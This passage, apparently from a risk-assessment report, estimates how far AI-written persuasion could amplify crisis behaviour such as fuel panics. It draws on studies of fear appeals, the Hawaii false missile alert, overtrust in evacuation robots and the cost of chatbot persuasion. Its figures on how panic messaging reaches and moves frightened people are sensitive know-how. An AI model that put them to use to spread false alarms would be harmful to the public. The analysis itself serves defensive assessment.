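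In a fuel crisis, the people most like prior supporters are drivers who already fear a shortage. Suppose a message raises the share of worried drivers who refuel early by 8 percentage points and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is then 2 points in a region where a quarter of drivers are worried and 4 points in a region where half are. An assessor who applied one region's average to the other would be wrong by a factor of two, even though the message had the same effect on each kind of driver. Worried drivers are also the most likely to refuel early because of the news alone, so many of them may already count toward B.

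### Intentions, survey answers and follow-through

Psychologists have long studied intention as a step between attitude and act. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, cite a synthesis of 422 studies in which intentions correlated at 0.53 with later behavior. That correlation is strong by the standards of psychology, but it doesn't show how much changing a person's intention would change their behavior, because people who intend to exercise, for example, may differ in many other ways from people who don't.

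Experiments give a lower figure. Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combined 47 tests in which researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then measured what they did. On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36, a little over half as much. If that ratio applied to the message that moves drivers by 0.4 standard deviations, the effective shift would be about 0.22. The gain would fall from 6 points to 2.9 with the line at 1.6, and from 0.6 points to 0.24 with the line at 2.8.

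This correction is only a rough guide. The ratio averages over very different behaviors, and an attitude is a step further from action than an intention. In the petition experiments, the effect on behavior was also larger than the attitude shift would suggest.

Most of the gap comes from people whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers", who intend to act and then don't. Some forget. In one experiment they describe, 8% of healthy young participants failed to carry out an intended action after a delay of just five seconds, and 24% failed when something else divided their attention. Others miss a brief opportunity or never make the necessary preparations. Sheeran and Webb report that people carry out easy intentions more often than difficult ones. A driver can top up her tank on the way home, but a family that means to leave town has to pack, agree on a destination and probably find fuel,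 so the family is likely to follow through much less often. Participants in the petition experiments had the form in front of them as soon as the chat ended, so they had almost no time to forget.

Surveys are also subject to *hypothetical bias*, the tendency to overstate what one would do when the question has no consequences. Economists measure it by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 such comparisons from 28 studies and found a median ratio of stated to actual amounts of 1.35, with a long tail of much higher values. A later review of 159 comparisons by Kanya et al. (2019) found a mean ratio of 3.2, with a range from 0.7 to 11.8. The two figures may differ partly because a few extreme ratios raise a mean far more than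 a median.

Both figures concern amounts of money, but a whole-chain estimate requires the share of people who act, so neither figure can serve as a conversion factor for crises. If 30% of residents tell a pollster that they would flee, dividing by 3.2 gives 9%, but nothing in these reviews supports that step. Some simulations of infrastructure attacks and bank runs use survey answers to set how many people act, so the problem matters for whole-chain estimates.

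If everyone in an experiment doubles their stated willingness to act, the ratio between the treatment and control groups is still right. But survey answers can also mislead about which message works. *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* compares a field trial of vaccination reminders with three online experiments, in which 3,181 people saw the same reminders and stated their intentions. Online, adding a video slightly increased interest in the vaccine, while language that encouraged people to feel that the dose was theirs had no detectable effect. The field trial had produced a different pattern.

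Outcomes within one study can move in opposite directions. In *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, a message about working together on climate change made people more willing to share climate information on social media. It also reduced how much they did in a tree-planting task, the study's measure of behavior. An assessor who used shares or clicks as a proxy for an act that takes more effort could get the direction of the effect wrong.

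The gap between willingness and action can be wide when the act costs money. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, followed 2,671 parents of middle-school girls in China for two weeks. Most had to pay for the vaccine themselves, at $48 or more per dose. At the end, 68.1% of parents in the control group said they were willing to have their daughters vaccinated, but only 1.8% had done so or made an appointment. Two weeks is a short time for a decision that can wait, though it would be a long time in a fuel shortage. An assessor who treated willingness as action over that period would have overestimated action nearly fortyfold.

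Parents in the other group could use a chatbot built on a large language model, and 7.1% of them vaccinated their daughters or made an appointment. Their willingness and their confidence in the vaccine did not change detectably more than the control group's. As with the petitions, the AI system seems to have helped people who were already willing to act, more than it made others willing. However, 75 of the 92 girls counted as successes in the chatbot group had only an appointment. The other 17 had received a dose, compared with one girl in the control group.

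### Carrying an effect to a different baseline rate

Suppose an assessor accepts the petition result and wants to apply it to an act that only 1% of people would otherwise take. Using an effect measured in one setting to predict the effect in another is called *transport*. The prediction depends on which measure of the effect stays constant when the baseline rate changes.

The main text of the petition study doesn't give the share of the control group who signed, so 20% serves here as an illustration. An increase of 19.7 points brings that share to 39.7%. If the rare act increases by the same number of points, it goes from 1% to 20.7%. In the petition example, the odds of signing rise from 0.25 to 0.66, an odds ratio of about 2.6. If the same odds ratio applies to the rare act, it goes from 1% to 2.6%, a gain of about 1.6 points. With 100,000 people reached in time, as in the fuel case, the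 first assumption gives 19,700 extra acts and the second gives about 1,600.

The answer also depends on the illustrative assumption that 20% of the control group signed. If 5% had signed, the odds ratio would be 6.2 and the gain at a 1% baseline would be 4.9 percentage points. If 40% had signed, the gain at that baseline would be 1.2 points.

Medical researchers face the same choice when they apply a drug trial to new patients. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a treatment for high blood pressure that lowered the five-year risk of stroke from 1.5% to 0.9% in one group of patients and from 20% to 12% in another. The drug's effect was about 13 times as large in the high-risk group when measured in percentage points (8 against 0.6), but the same in both groups when measured as a ratio, since each group's risk fell to 0.6 times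 its original level.

The table below applies five such assumptions to the petition result. The 5% column matches the share of drivers who refuel early anyway in the fuel case, and the 70% column represents a public in which most people are already acting.

| What stays constant | Gain at a 1% baseline | Gain at 5% | Gain at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, 19.7 points | 19.7 points | 19.7 points | 19.7 points |
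| Ratio of the two shares, about 2 | 1.0 | 4.9 | Impossible (139% would act) |
| Odds ratio, about 2.6 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 16.0 |
| Shift toward the line for acting, 0.58 standard deviations | 3.0 | 9.4 | 16.5 |
| Share of non-actors who change course, 24.6% | 24.4 | 23.4 | 7.4 |

The difference in points has advantages. It is what an experiment estimates most directly, and the effect in a whole population is the average of the effects in its subgroups. Colnet and colleagues show that it also generally takes less information to apply to another population. An analyst has to adjust for characteristics that change how well the treatment works, such as prior sympathy with a petition, but not for everything else that predicts the outcome. They add that for yes-or-no outcomes this advantage holds only at some baseline rates. For example, if 90% of people already take an act, the treatment can't raise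 that share by 19.7 points.

The odds ratio never predicts a probability above 100%, and it gives consistent answers whether the analyst counts the people who flee or the people who stay. It also fits the idea that people who reject a rare, costly act are mostly a long way from taking it. But the odds ratio for a mixed population can be smaller than the odds ratio within each group. Suppose half a population has a baseline probability of 1% and the other half 50%, and a message has an odds ratio of 2.6 in each half. The odds ratio for the whole population is about 1.7. An assessor who took 1.7 from a mixed sample and applied it to a group with a uniform baseline would underestimate the effect.

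The last row of the table assumes that everyone who would not have acted has the same chance of changing course. It adapts a model that Colnet and colleagues base on Russian roulette, in which everyone who would otherwise have survived faces the same added chance of death. The assumption is plausible when the baseline is low because people haven't heard of any reason to act. Hardly anyone queues for fuel on an ordinary day, but a believable report of a shortage could lead a large share of drivers to do so. Once everyone has heard the news, most of the drivers who still stay home have decided against queuing, so the odds ratio or the moving line is a better guide. The cause of a low baseline therefore matters as much as its size, and a pure hoax may call for a different scale from a real attack.

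Trials with low baselines offer a partial check. In the Chinese trial, the chatbot added 5.3 points to a baseline of 1.8%, an odds ratio of about 4.1. *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina* (Brown, Barrera and colleagues, 2024) reports a far larger trial, with 249,705 people, that used official records to measure how many got their next COVID-19 dose within four weeks. In the control group 0.70% did, and a WhatsApp chatbot added 1.56 points, an odds ratio of about 3.3. Across these two trials and the second petition experiment, the gain in points varies by a factor of more than 12, from 1.56 to 19.7, but the odds ratio varies by a factor of only 1.6 if the baseline for the petitions was about 20%.

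That is modest support for the odds ratio. The trials have different baselines, but they also differ in nearly everything else, including the country, the act and the technology. The Argentine chatbot offered menus of replies instead of free conversation. It told people where they could get a dose, asked them to choose a date and reminded them the day before. Everyone in that trial had already accepted at least one dose. Both chatbots helped people do something that health authorities recommended, so neither result shows that a deceptive message would have a similar effect on an act that they don't recommend.

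Multiplying the Argentine figure of 1.56 points by effective exposure, e, would count exposure twice. Brown and colleagues compared everyone assigned to the chatbot with everyone assigned to the control group, so the figure already includes people who ignored the chatbot. Only 25% of those who received the first message clicked through it. A single one-way WhatsApp reminder added 0.57 points on its own, more than a third of the chatbot's effect, so part of the 1.56 points did not require an interactive system.

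Voting research has more experiments but has not settled the matter either. According to *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, an election's prominence is a key predictor of how well mobilization works, because it affects overall turnout, but researchers account for it only sometimes. Most of the available estimates therefore lack the information an assessor would need to apply them to elections with a different baseline turnout.

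### What would measure this step

A better experiment would keep the message and the type of participant the same and vary only the act. Researchers could randomly offer each participant one of several harmless but increasingly demanding acts, from filling in a form to giving up £20 of their own money or making a trip across town. With real money or time at stake, hypothetical bias would not arise. If the rates of acting in the control groups ranged from, say, 1% to 50%, researchers could see directly which measure of the effect varies least between acts, whether the difference in rates, the odds ratio or something else. To isolate AI's contribution, each act would also need a group that received the best message a person could write. The researchers would also have to record participants' prior sympathy and make some of them wait a few hours between the message and the chance to act.

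The main obstacle is finding acts that demand enough of people to resemble crisis behavior but that researchers can ethically induce. No ethics board would approve an experiment that started a fuel panic, so estimates for the most demanding acts would always require some extrapolation. Sample size is a smaller obstacle. About 1,100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2.6%, and far fewer would be enough to distinguish a rise to 2.6% from a rise to 20.7%.

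An easier test is already possible because Hackenburg and colleagues have published their data, including how often the control group signed each of the ten petitions in the two experiments. Anyone could check whether the effect varies less between petitions when it is measured in percentage points or as an odds ratio. The result would apply only to signing petitions, but the test would use real baseline rates instead of the illustrative 20%.

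## How fear, uncertainty and time pressure change the effect

The crisis modifier, c, adjusts Δp because laboratory participants were safe and unhurried. It is the effect of a message on people in a crisis divided by its effect on similar people in calm conditions. If a message raises early refueling by 6 percentage points among calm drivers and by 9 points among frightened ones, c is 1.5.

To measure c directly, researchers would have to run the same persuasion experiment in calm conditions and in something close to a crisis. Nobody appears to have done this with an AI system, so an assessor has to estimate c from research on fear, uncertainty and time pressure, much of which predates today's chatbots.

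Fear also raises B and the baseline rate, so it is easy to count twice. Converting Δp to the crisis baseline already accounts for the higher baseline rate. The crisis modifier should cover only how much more or less a message moves a given person because she is afraid, unsure or short of time.

### Fear

Psychologists have mostly studied fear through *fear appeals*, messages that stress the harm awaiting people who ignore a recommendation. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples totaling 27,372 people. People who saw a fear appeal were 0.29 standard deviations closer to the recommended attitudes, intentions and behaviors than people in comparison groups (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

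That figure can't serve as c, because the fear in these experiments came from the message. In a crisis most of it comes from the event, and an attacker's messages reach people who are already afraid. The comparison between highly and moderately frightening messages is more relevant. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that the extra fear made no detectable difference in 21 samples from studies with at least three levels of fear (-0.05 standard deviations, interval -0.34 to 0.24). They suggest that beyond some level, more fear adds nothing. If an attack has already frightened people to that level, c would stay near 1. But the interval is wide enough to allow a sizable gain or loss.

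Researchers had participants report their fear in only 71 of the 248 samples. In those samples, fear appeals raised fear by one standard deviation on average. The average persuasive effect was 0.29, which suggests that even a large increase in fear shifts people only moderately, although the two averages come from different sets of samples.

The kind of act matters too. The average effect was 0.43 for acts that people do once, such as getting a vaccination, and 0.21 for repeated acts. It was also 0.43 for messages with an *efficacy* statement, which says that people can take the recommended step or that it will work, and 0.21 for messages without one. Drivers can refuel in a single trip and already know how. Fear may therefore have more influence on a fuel panic than on the response to a chemical leak, when many people wouldn't know where to go.

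Peters, Ruiter and Kok used stricter criteria in *Threatening communication*. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behavior, and six qualified. Threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. Six studies are too few for a firm conclusion, but studies in this literature rarely measure behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, only one of which did. In that study, a flipchart with a fear appeal led to no more tetanus vaccinations than a flipchart without one.

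Fear also affects where people look for information and whom they believe. In *Anxious Politics* (2015), the political scientists Bethany Albertson and Shana Kushner Gadarian report experiments on public health, immigration, terrorism and climate change. Anxious participants sought more information, paid particular attention to threatening news, and put more trust in those they thought could protect them. In a crisis, anxious people may be easier for an attacker to reach, but more inclined to believe a fire chief or a health agency than an unfamiliar account.

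Even a shocking attack doesn't frighten everyone. After the 2018 nerve agent poisoning in the English city of Salisbury, researchers surveyed 500 local people for *Public responses to the Salisbury Novichok incident*. They classed 40.6% as having some anxiety and 7.0% as highly anxious, and 5.2% saw any risk to their own health. If fear doubled a message's effect on the highly anxious and left it unchanged for everyone else, the average c would be 1.07. If it doubled the effect on everyone with some anxiety, c would be about 1.4.

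Anxious people seem to act more, but an assessor should count most of that extra action under B. In *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)*, the 8.6% of participants who had stockpiled food, fuel or other essentials averaged 11 on a 21-point anxiety scale, compared with 7.6 for the rest. The survey can't show whether anxiety caused the stockpiling, and it didn't test whether anxious people were easier to persuade.

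### Uncertainty and milling

People who receive a warning seldom act on it at once. In Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry's Protective Action Decision Model, a standard account in disaster research, people first have to notice and understand the warning. They then ask whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves, what they could do, and whether they have to do it now. If they can't answer one of these questions, they tend to look for more information before they act. They watch what others are doing, phone relatives and compare news reports, which disaster researchers call *milling*.

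People can take a long time to evacuate even when the danger is real. Some were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation of the World Trade Center after the 1993 bombing (Wagner, 2021, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*).

Milling could lower c, because people who check a false claim may find out it is false. It could also raise c, because people looking for answers pay attention to whoever offers one. Which happens probably depends on what they find and how soon they have to act. If people need to act within minutes, many will still be checking when time runs out. Assessors should count that loss under effective exposure, since it has the same effect as a message arriving too late. In a two-day fuel shortage, by contrast, a driver has time to spend an hour checking and still join the queue.

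*Human Decision-Making in Crowds in a Virtual Flood Scenario* reports an experiment in which 84 participants went through simulated floods in virtual reality. Participants tended to follow the crowd, even into floodwater. When information about where to go was unclear, they relied more on the crowd and took longer to set off. The crowd's influence weakened when the water was very high. An uncertain public may therefore pay more attention to the people around it than to any message, which matters for both c and the follow-on rate. The result for high water suggests that visible danger limits how far others can mislead people. That limit may not apply to a fuel shortage, because drivers can't see how much fuel the region has left.

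### The Hawaii missile alert

A mistaken official warning lets researchers observe how people respond to a frightening false message without sending one themselves. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent an alert to phones, televisions and radios across the state. It said that a ballistic missile was incoming, that people should take shelter immediately and that this was not a drill. The agency did not retract it through the same channels until 38 minutes later.

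According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic* (2019), most island residents surveyed did not seek shelter at once but looked for more information, mainly from major news outlets and social media. Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, analyzed 5,880 original tweets from the 38 minutes before the retraction. One of the four themes they identified was trying to verify the alert. The others were taking in the news, passing it on and expressing emotion.

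Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, coded media interviews with 207 people who had received the warning. The categories that involve seeking shelter add up to 70 mentions, about a third of the sample, which is consistent with the survey's finding that most people did not immediately take shelter. The paper seems to contradict the survey because it concludes that most of the interviewees, 136, took protective action, but that count includes 23 people who called or texted to warn someone else and 22 who called or texted to express emotion.

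The interviews are less clear about whether people checked the alert. Gissing and Avci estimate that 64 people may not have tried to verify it. Interviewees mentioned ways of checking, from social media to listening for sirens, 87 times, so at most 42% of the sample described checking. Neither number is precise, because journalists chose the interviewees and didn't ask everyone the same questions.

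Fear was common, but researchers found little sign of disorder. Jennifer Trivedi, a disaster researcher who began interviewing people in Hawaii two days after the alert, said in the University of Delaware's *False-alarm lessons* that the most common reaction was confusion and that almost nobody used the word "panic". Similarly, *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) repeats the finding that people in emergencies usually move in a calm and orderly way.

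The fear also continued after the alert ended. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert* describes an analysis of 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people. Expressed anxiety rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes while people waited for the missile, or about 9% over the 38-minute wait. For some people, it stayed high for at least two days. An assessor should therefore not assume that c returns to 1 as soon as an emergency ends.

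The alert had advantages that an attacker's messages would normally lack. It came from the government over an official channel, reached most of the state within moments, and fit with months of news about North Korean missile tests. If many people hesitated even then, a warning from an unfamiliar account would probably prompt fewer people to act immediately. But people in Hawaii may also have hesitated because the task was difficult. Many told Trivedi that they had no clear idea how to shelter from a missile, whereas drivers who hear of a fuel shortage know they can go and buy fuel.

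None of the Hawaii studies gives a value for c. To calculate one, researchers would also need to know how the same people would have responded to an equally credible warning while calm, and a credible missile warning is unlikely to leave people calm.

### Time pressure

Hurried people are worse at recognizing falsehoods. In *Fake news, fast and slow* (2020), Bago, Rand and Pennycook showed true and false news headlines to 1,635 online participants. Some had to judge each headline within seconds while keeping a pattern in memory, and could then take as long as they liked to reconsider. Others judged each headline once, with no time limit. Participants believed false headlines more when they were hurried than when they had unlimited time, whether they were reconsidering or judging for the first time. Belief in true headlines did not show this difference.

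This is a reason to expect c to exceed 1 for false messages. However, the participants corrected some of their mistakes once they had time to think, and people who are milling also have that time. Hurry would therefore matter most when people act before they can reconsider. The study also measured belief in political headlines, with nothing at stake, so it doesn't show how much more often hurried people would act on a falsehood.

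Time pressure also limits how much of a message people take in. Based on the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, if Δp comes from conversations but a crisis leaves people time only for a short message, c is about 0.7 before any adjustment for fear. This reduction does not apply if Δp comes from experiments with short messages. If Δp instead measures AI's lead over a skilled human persuader, c could be close to zero, since that lead disappeared when the AI systems had to write at human length and speed.

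### A robot in a smoke-filled building

In one laboratory experiment, people took directions from a robot in what they had reason to think was a fire. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" lead each participant to a conference room while a hidden researcher controlled it. For half of the participants, the robot performed badly on the way. It could enter the wrong room and circle twice before finding the right one, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

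While each participant sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the robot, now lit up and pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had just seen it make mistakes.

The small sample is enough to show that compliance was high in this setting. All 26 participants complied, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 100% for the true rate. The sample is much weaker evidence on whether a poor record reduces trust. For the 13 participants who had seen the robot fail, the interval starts at about 75%, so the study could have missed a fairly large loss of trust. Most volunteers were college students, which adds uncertainty that the intervals don't cover.

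The building's layout is a bigger problem for estimating a treatment effect. The participants had come in through the hallway that was now full of smoke, past a doorway marked with exit signs, and the robot pointed somewhere else. Even without a robot, people might have turned away from the smoke. The experiment had no group without one, so it doesn't show how many of the 26 chose the back exit because of the robot. Following the robot also wasn't clearly a mistake, since a label and a confident gesture are reasonable evidence when the alternative is to walk into smoke.

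The researchers also ran small exploratory tests in which the robot's directions were plainly bad. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most participants did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that only three of the 42 people in the main experiment and these tests used the marked exit. These tests are better evidence of overtrust, but they involved only 16 people, some of whom may have been confused rather than trusting.

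Other experiments with guide robots found very different rates of people following the robot. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes a study with 112 people in which a smoke alarm went off without warning and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. But Wagner cites an experiment by another group in which a robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees to follow its guidance. An assessor who treated one of these studies as typical could be wrong by a factor of about eight.

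A robot's mistakes also mattered much more in an online experiment than in the one with smoke. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked online participants to escape from a virtual maze, either for a bonus that rewarded speed or before a deadline for survival. In each of two rounds, participants could choose whether to use a robot guide. When the robot performed badly, the share who said they trusted it fell by 53%, and people who reported trust were much more likely to use it. Both experiments put people under time pressure, so time pressure alone can't explain why participants in the smoke followed a robot that had failed. Georgia Tech's researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure in the more realistic emergency. Its earlier mistakes in the building may also have mattered less because they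 had nothing to do with finding a fire exit.

These results give an assessor some reason to consider values of c above 1 when a machine is physically present, looks official and offers the only guidance available. Social media posts rarely meet those conditions, though a talking system could come closer. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that explanations made people in a simulated emergency more likely to follow a robot when a crowd was going a different way. Chatbots can explain almost any instruction, but this experiment doesn't show whether their explanations would have the same effect on people in real danger.

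### Long conversations in short emergencies

An emergency can leave little time for the attentive conversations that produced the largest AI effects. People in Hawaii who believed the alert had perhaps 12 to 15 minutes before impact, and a nine-minute laboratory conversation would have taken most of that time. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges with the model. A two-day fuel shortage leaves enough time for such a conversation, but drivers have little reason to have one with a stranger who contacts them online.

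People who are milling, or searching for information before they act on a warning, might turn to a chatbot they already use. Some users of X did this during tsunami alerts, and Grok wrongly told them that the alerts were over. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to flee has chosen the source, is attentive and wants an answer. This is closer to the conditions of a laboratory study than scrolling through a social media feed is, and fear may make the person more attentive than a paid participant.

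But an attacker does not normally control that chatbot, and the harm could come from the chatbot's own errors or from false reports that it repeats. An assessor should therefore estimate this path separately, with its own figures for exposure and effect. Applying the effect of a long conversation to everyone who only sees an attacker's post would combine the largest effect with the largest audience, although few people would both see the post and have such a conversation.

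People's responses also depend on who seems to be speaking. Boston College's *Mobilizing action* (2026) describes four studies of about 55,000 Americans by researchers there and at Princeton. In two online experiments, participants chose between policies or products that differed in which groups supported or opposed them. The researchers also tested donations to a data privacy nonprofit and Facebook advertisements for energy-saving appliances. Joint support from scientists and ordinary citizens consistently encouraged people to act, even when government bodies and companies were opposed.

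The "crises" in these studies were slow, such as climate change, vaccines and data privacy, and nobody had to decide within the hour. A frightened public may rely more on officials, as Albertson and Gadarian's work suggests. The studies are still a reason not to assume that a government statement will settle the matter if scientists and neighbors seem to disagree with it. They don't provide an estimate of c, because none of them compared calm people with frightened ones.

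People may be warier of a message if they know AI wrote it, but in an emergency they often won't know. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that after Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast in October 2026, an emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate chatbot-made graphic of where high winds might threaten the coast. People who saw the graphic would have judged it by the official who published it. Most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but experts told Bittle that its use is probably already widespread. An assessor should therefore not lower c for distrust of AI unless people are likely to recognize that AI wrote the message.

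### What researchers can do without causing harm

Researchers can't ethically answer these questions by making people believe they are in danger. Akbulut and colleagues cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 report by a US national commission on research ethics, under which researchers should avoid harming participants and obtain their informed consent. Consent makes fear hard to study, because people who have agreed to a staged emergency know they are safe. A false public warning would reach people who never agreed to take part, and some could get hurt fleeing.

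The smoke-alarm experiments show that researchers can still stage a brief danger for a few people in a building they control. But Terfurth, Burkard and Gerhold (2025), in *Evacuation Behaviour in Crowded Virtual Environment*, note that highly realistic field simulations are expensive and may cause participants undue stress, and they recommend virtual reality as an alternative. Virtual reality lets researchers repeat the same flood or fire with different messages, but participants know they can take off the headset. Drills involve real buildings and real crowds, though people who know it is a drill have little reason to be afraid. Wagner argues that researchers cannot assume laboratory results hold in real emergencies and should check simulations against experiments with real robots in realistic conditions.

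Estimating c directly would require four groups. Two would do a task in calm conditions, and two would do the same task with a deadline and a simulated danger. In each pair, one group would talk to a persuasive AI system and the other would read the best message a person could write. Dividing the AI system's added effect under pressure by its added effect in calm conditions would give c for AI's contribution.

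Such an experiment would have to be much larger than existing ones, such as the virtual flood experiments, which had 84 participants. Suppose 20% of each comparison group act, and the AI system adds 6 percentage points in calm conditions and 12 under pressure, so c is 2. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each of the four groups, or 6,400 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two effects.

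### A range for the crisis modifier

An assessor can still use the available evidence to set rough limits on c, provided that each limit is stated with its assumptions. A high estimate can start with the message that moves drivers by 0.4 standard deviations, where the threshold for acting is 1.6 standard deviations above the average. In calm conditions, this message adds 6 percentage points to the share who act. If fear increases the message's effect by the full 0.29 standard deviations that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals, the shift is 0.69 standard deviations, the gain is 12.7 points, and c is about 2.1. This estimate is generous because it assumes that everyone is frightened and that no one is yet so frightened that more fear would add nothing.

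A low value of c assumes that 42% of people check the message, the highest share that the Hawaii interviews directly support, and that all of them reject it. The effect then falls to 58% of its calm level. If people also read only a short message, instead of having a conversation as the laboratory participants did, the effect falls by a further 30%, and c is about 0.4. Assuming that everyone who checks rejects the message is harsh, since some will find others repeating the false claim. An assessor who models competing information separately should exclude the reduction for checking from c.

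| What Δp measures | What the crisis allows | Range for c |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a short message | A short message | 0.6 to 2 |
| Effect of a long conversation | A long conversation, for example with a chatbot people already use | 0.6 to 2 |
| Effect of a long conversation | A short message | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| AI's lead over a skilled human persuader in long conversations | Short messages from both | Close to 0 |

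A range from 0.4 to 2 is therefore defensible for most estimates, with 1 as a starting value because the evidence doesn't establish whether a crisis is more likely to strengthen or weaken the effect. The experiments with guide robots allow for higher values when an official-looking system is the only source of guidance, and the last row of the table allows for much lower ones.

In the fuel case, a Δp of 2 points and an audience of 100,000 gave 2,000 extra early fill-ups before imitation. With c between 0.4 and 2, the range is 800 to 4,000, or 1,000 to 5,000 with imitation. If each extra fill-up costs $200, the AI-attributable multiplier is between 1.01 and 1.05. But if 50,000 drivers would fill up early anyway and the stations can absorb at most 51,000 early fill-ups, there is no shortage at the low value of c, while at the high value demand exceeds capacity by 4,000.

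## How many people are reached, and what competes for their belief

The fuel case assumed that the attacker's messages reach 10% of the region's people in time to matter. The formula multiplies this figure by Δp, so the same percentage error in either one changes the estimate equally. Laboratory studies can't measure reach because they pay their audiences.

### Three steps to effective exposure

Effective exposure, e, is easier to estimate as the product of three shares: the share of the population that receives the message on screen, the share of recipients who attend to it by reading the post or answering the chatbot, and the share of those who do so while there is still time to act. If a post appears on the phones of 60% of residents, a quarter of them read it, and two-thirds of the readers do so while they can still join a queue, e is 10%.

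Having a conversation takes more effort than reading a post, so far fewer people do it. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. The advertisements reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, a rate of 0.88%. In the table below, only that rate comes from data.

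| | Short post | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of residents who receive it | 60% | 60% |
| Share of those who attend to it | 25% | 0.88% |
| Share of those who do so in time | 67% | 67% |
| Effective exposure | 10% | 0.35% |
| Effect on each exposed person | 2 points | 10 points |
| Extra acts per million residents | 2,000 | About 350 |

The conversation is five times as persuasive per person but leads to less than a fifth as many acts. Its 10-point effect averages 0.035 points across the whole region.

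The third share depends on how long people have to act. Beaty notes that viral posts can get half of their engagement in under two hours. If a post gets half in exactly two hours, and its rate of engagement keeps halving every two hours, only about 8% of its engagement comes in the first 15 minutes, which is roughly how long people in Hawaii thought they had. Nearly all of it would come during a two-day fuel shortage. The same post could therefore have 12 times the effective exposure in the slower crisis.

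### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues asked whether chatbots let a campaign persuade voters more cheaply than it already can. They used a two-step framework from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. They tested acceptance in two survey experiments with about 10,400 people. In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for giving undocumented immigrants in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. In the second, a newer chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

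They then estimated the cost of the first step. Each conversation cost from $2.39, with participants from Prolific, to $3.68, with unpaid volunteers recruited through Meta advertisements. Dividing these costs by the lasting 5-point effect gives $48 to $74 per persuaded voter. (The journal version has $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*) For conventional campaigning, they used an unskippable YouTube advertisement at $50 per thousand views and estimated $100 per persuaded voter.

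The arithmetic is right, but the comparison treats the two methods very differently. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect in the survey would carry over to a real campaign. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. The researchers used 1% for the advertisement and 100% for the chatbot. The next table applies the same percentage to both.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement, per persuaded voter | Chatbot, per persuaded voter |
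|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 to $7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $341 to $526 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $80 to $123 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |

The published comparison is between the top left and bottom right figures. Within any single row, the chatbot costs 48 to 74 times as much as the advertisement.

It is fair to assume that the chatbot keeps more of its survey effect outside the survey than the advertisement does, because a person who types replies is paying attention, while many people who "view" an advertisement are looking elsewhere. But to match the advertisement's $100, the chatbot would have to keep between 48% and 74% of that effect. Chen and colleagues doubt their own assumption that it keeps 100%, because the transcripts suggested that people who came through Meta were harder to persuade or less willing to engage than those on Prolific. They present the exercise as a way of setting bounds,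 and their chatbot figure is best read as a favorable case.

The finding of equal persuasiveness is also out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven more recent models, tested on two issues, shifted attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. More persuasive models lower the cost per persuaded voter, but they don't reach the 99% of Meta users who saw an offer of a dollar to have the conversation and didn't have it.

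### Why election costs transfer poorly to an emergency

An election campaign has months to reach people and is limited by money, but an attacker who wants to worsen a fuel shortage has only hours. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising would reach 42 million viewers, but we can't tell from that estimate how many people in one region it would reach the same day. Prolific, the cheapest source of conversations in the study, has about 110,000 active users in the United States. A typical region of one million people would have about 300 of them, and a campaign would run out of people to reach almost immediately.

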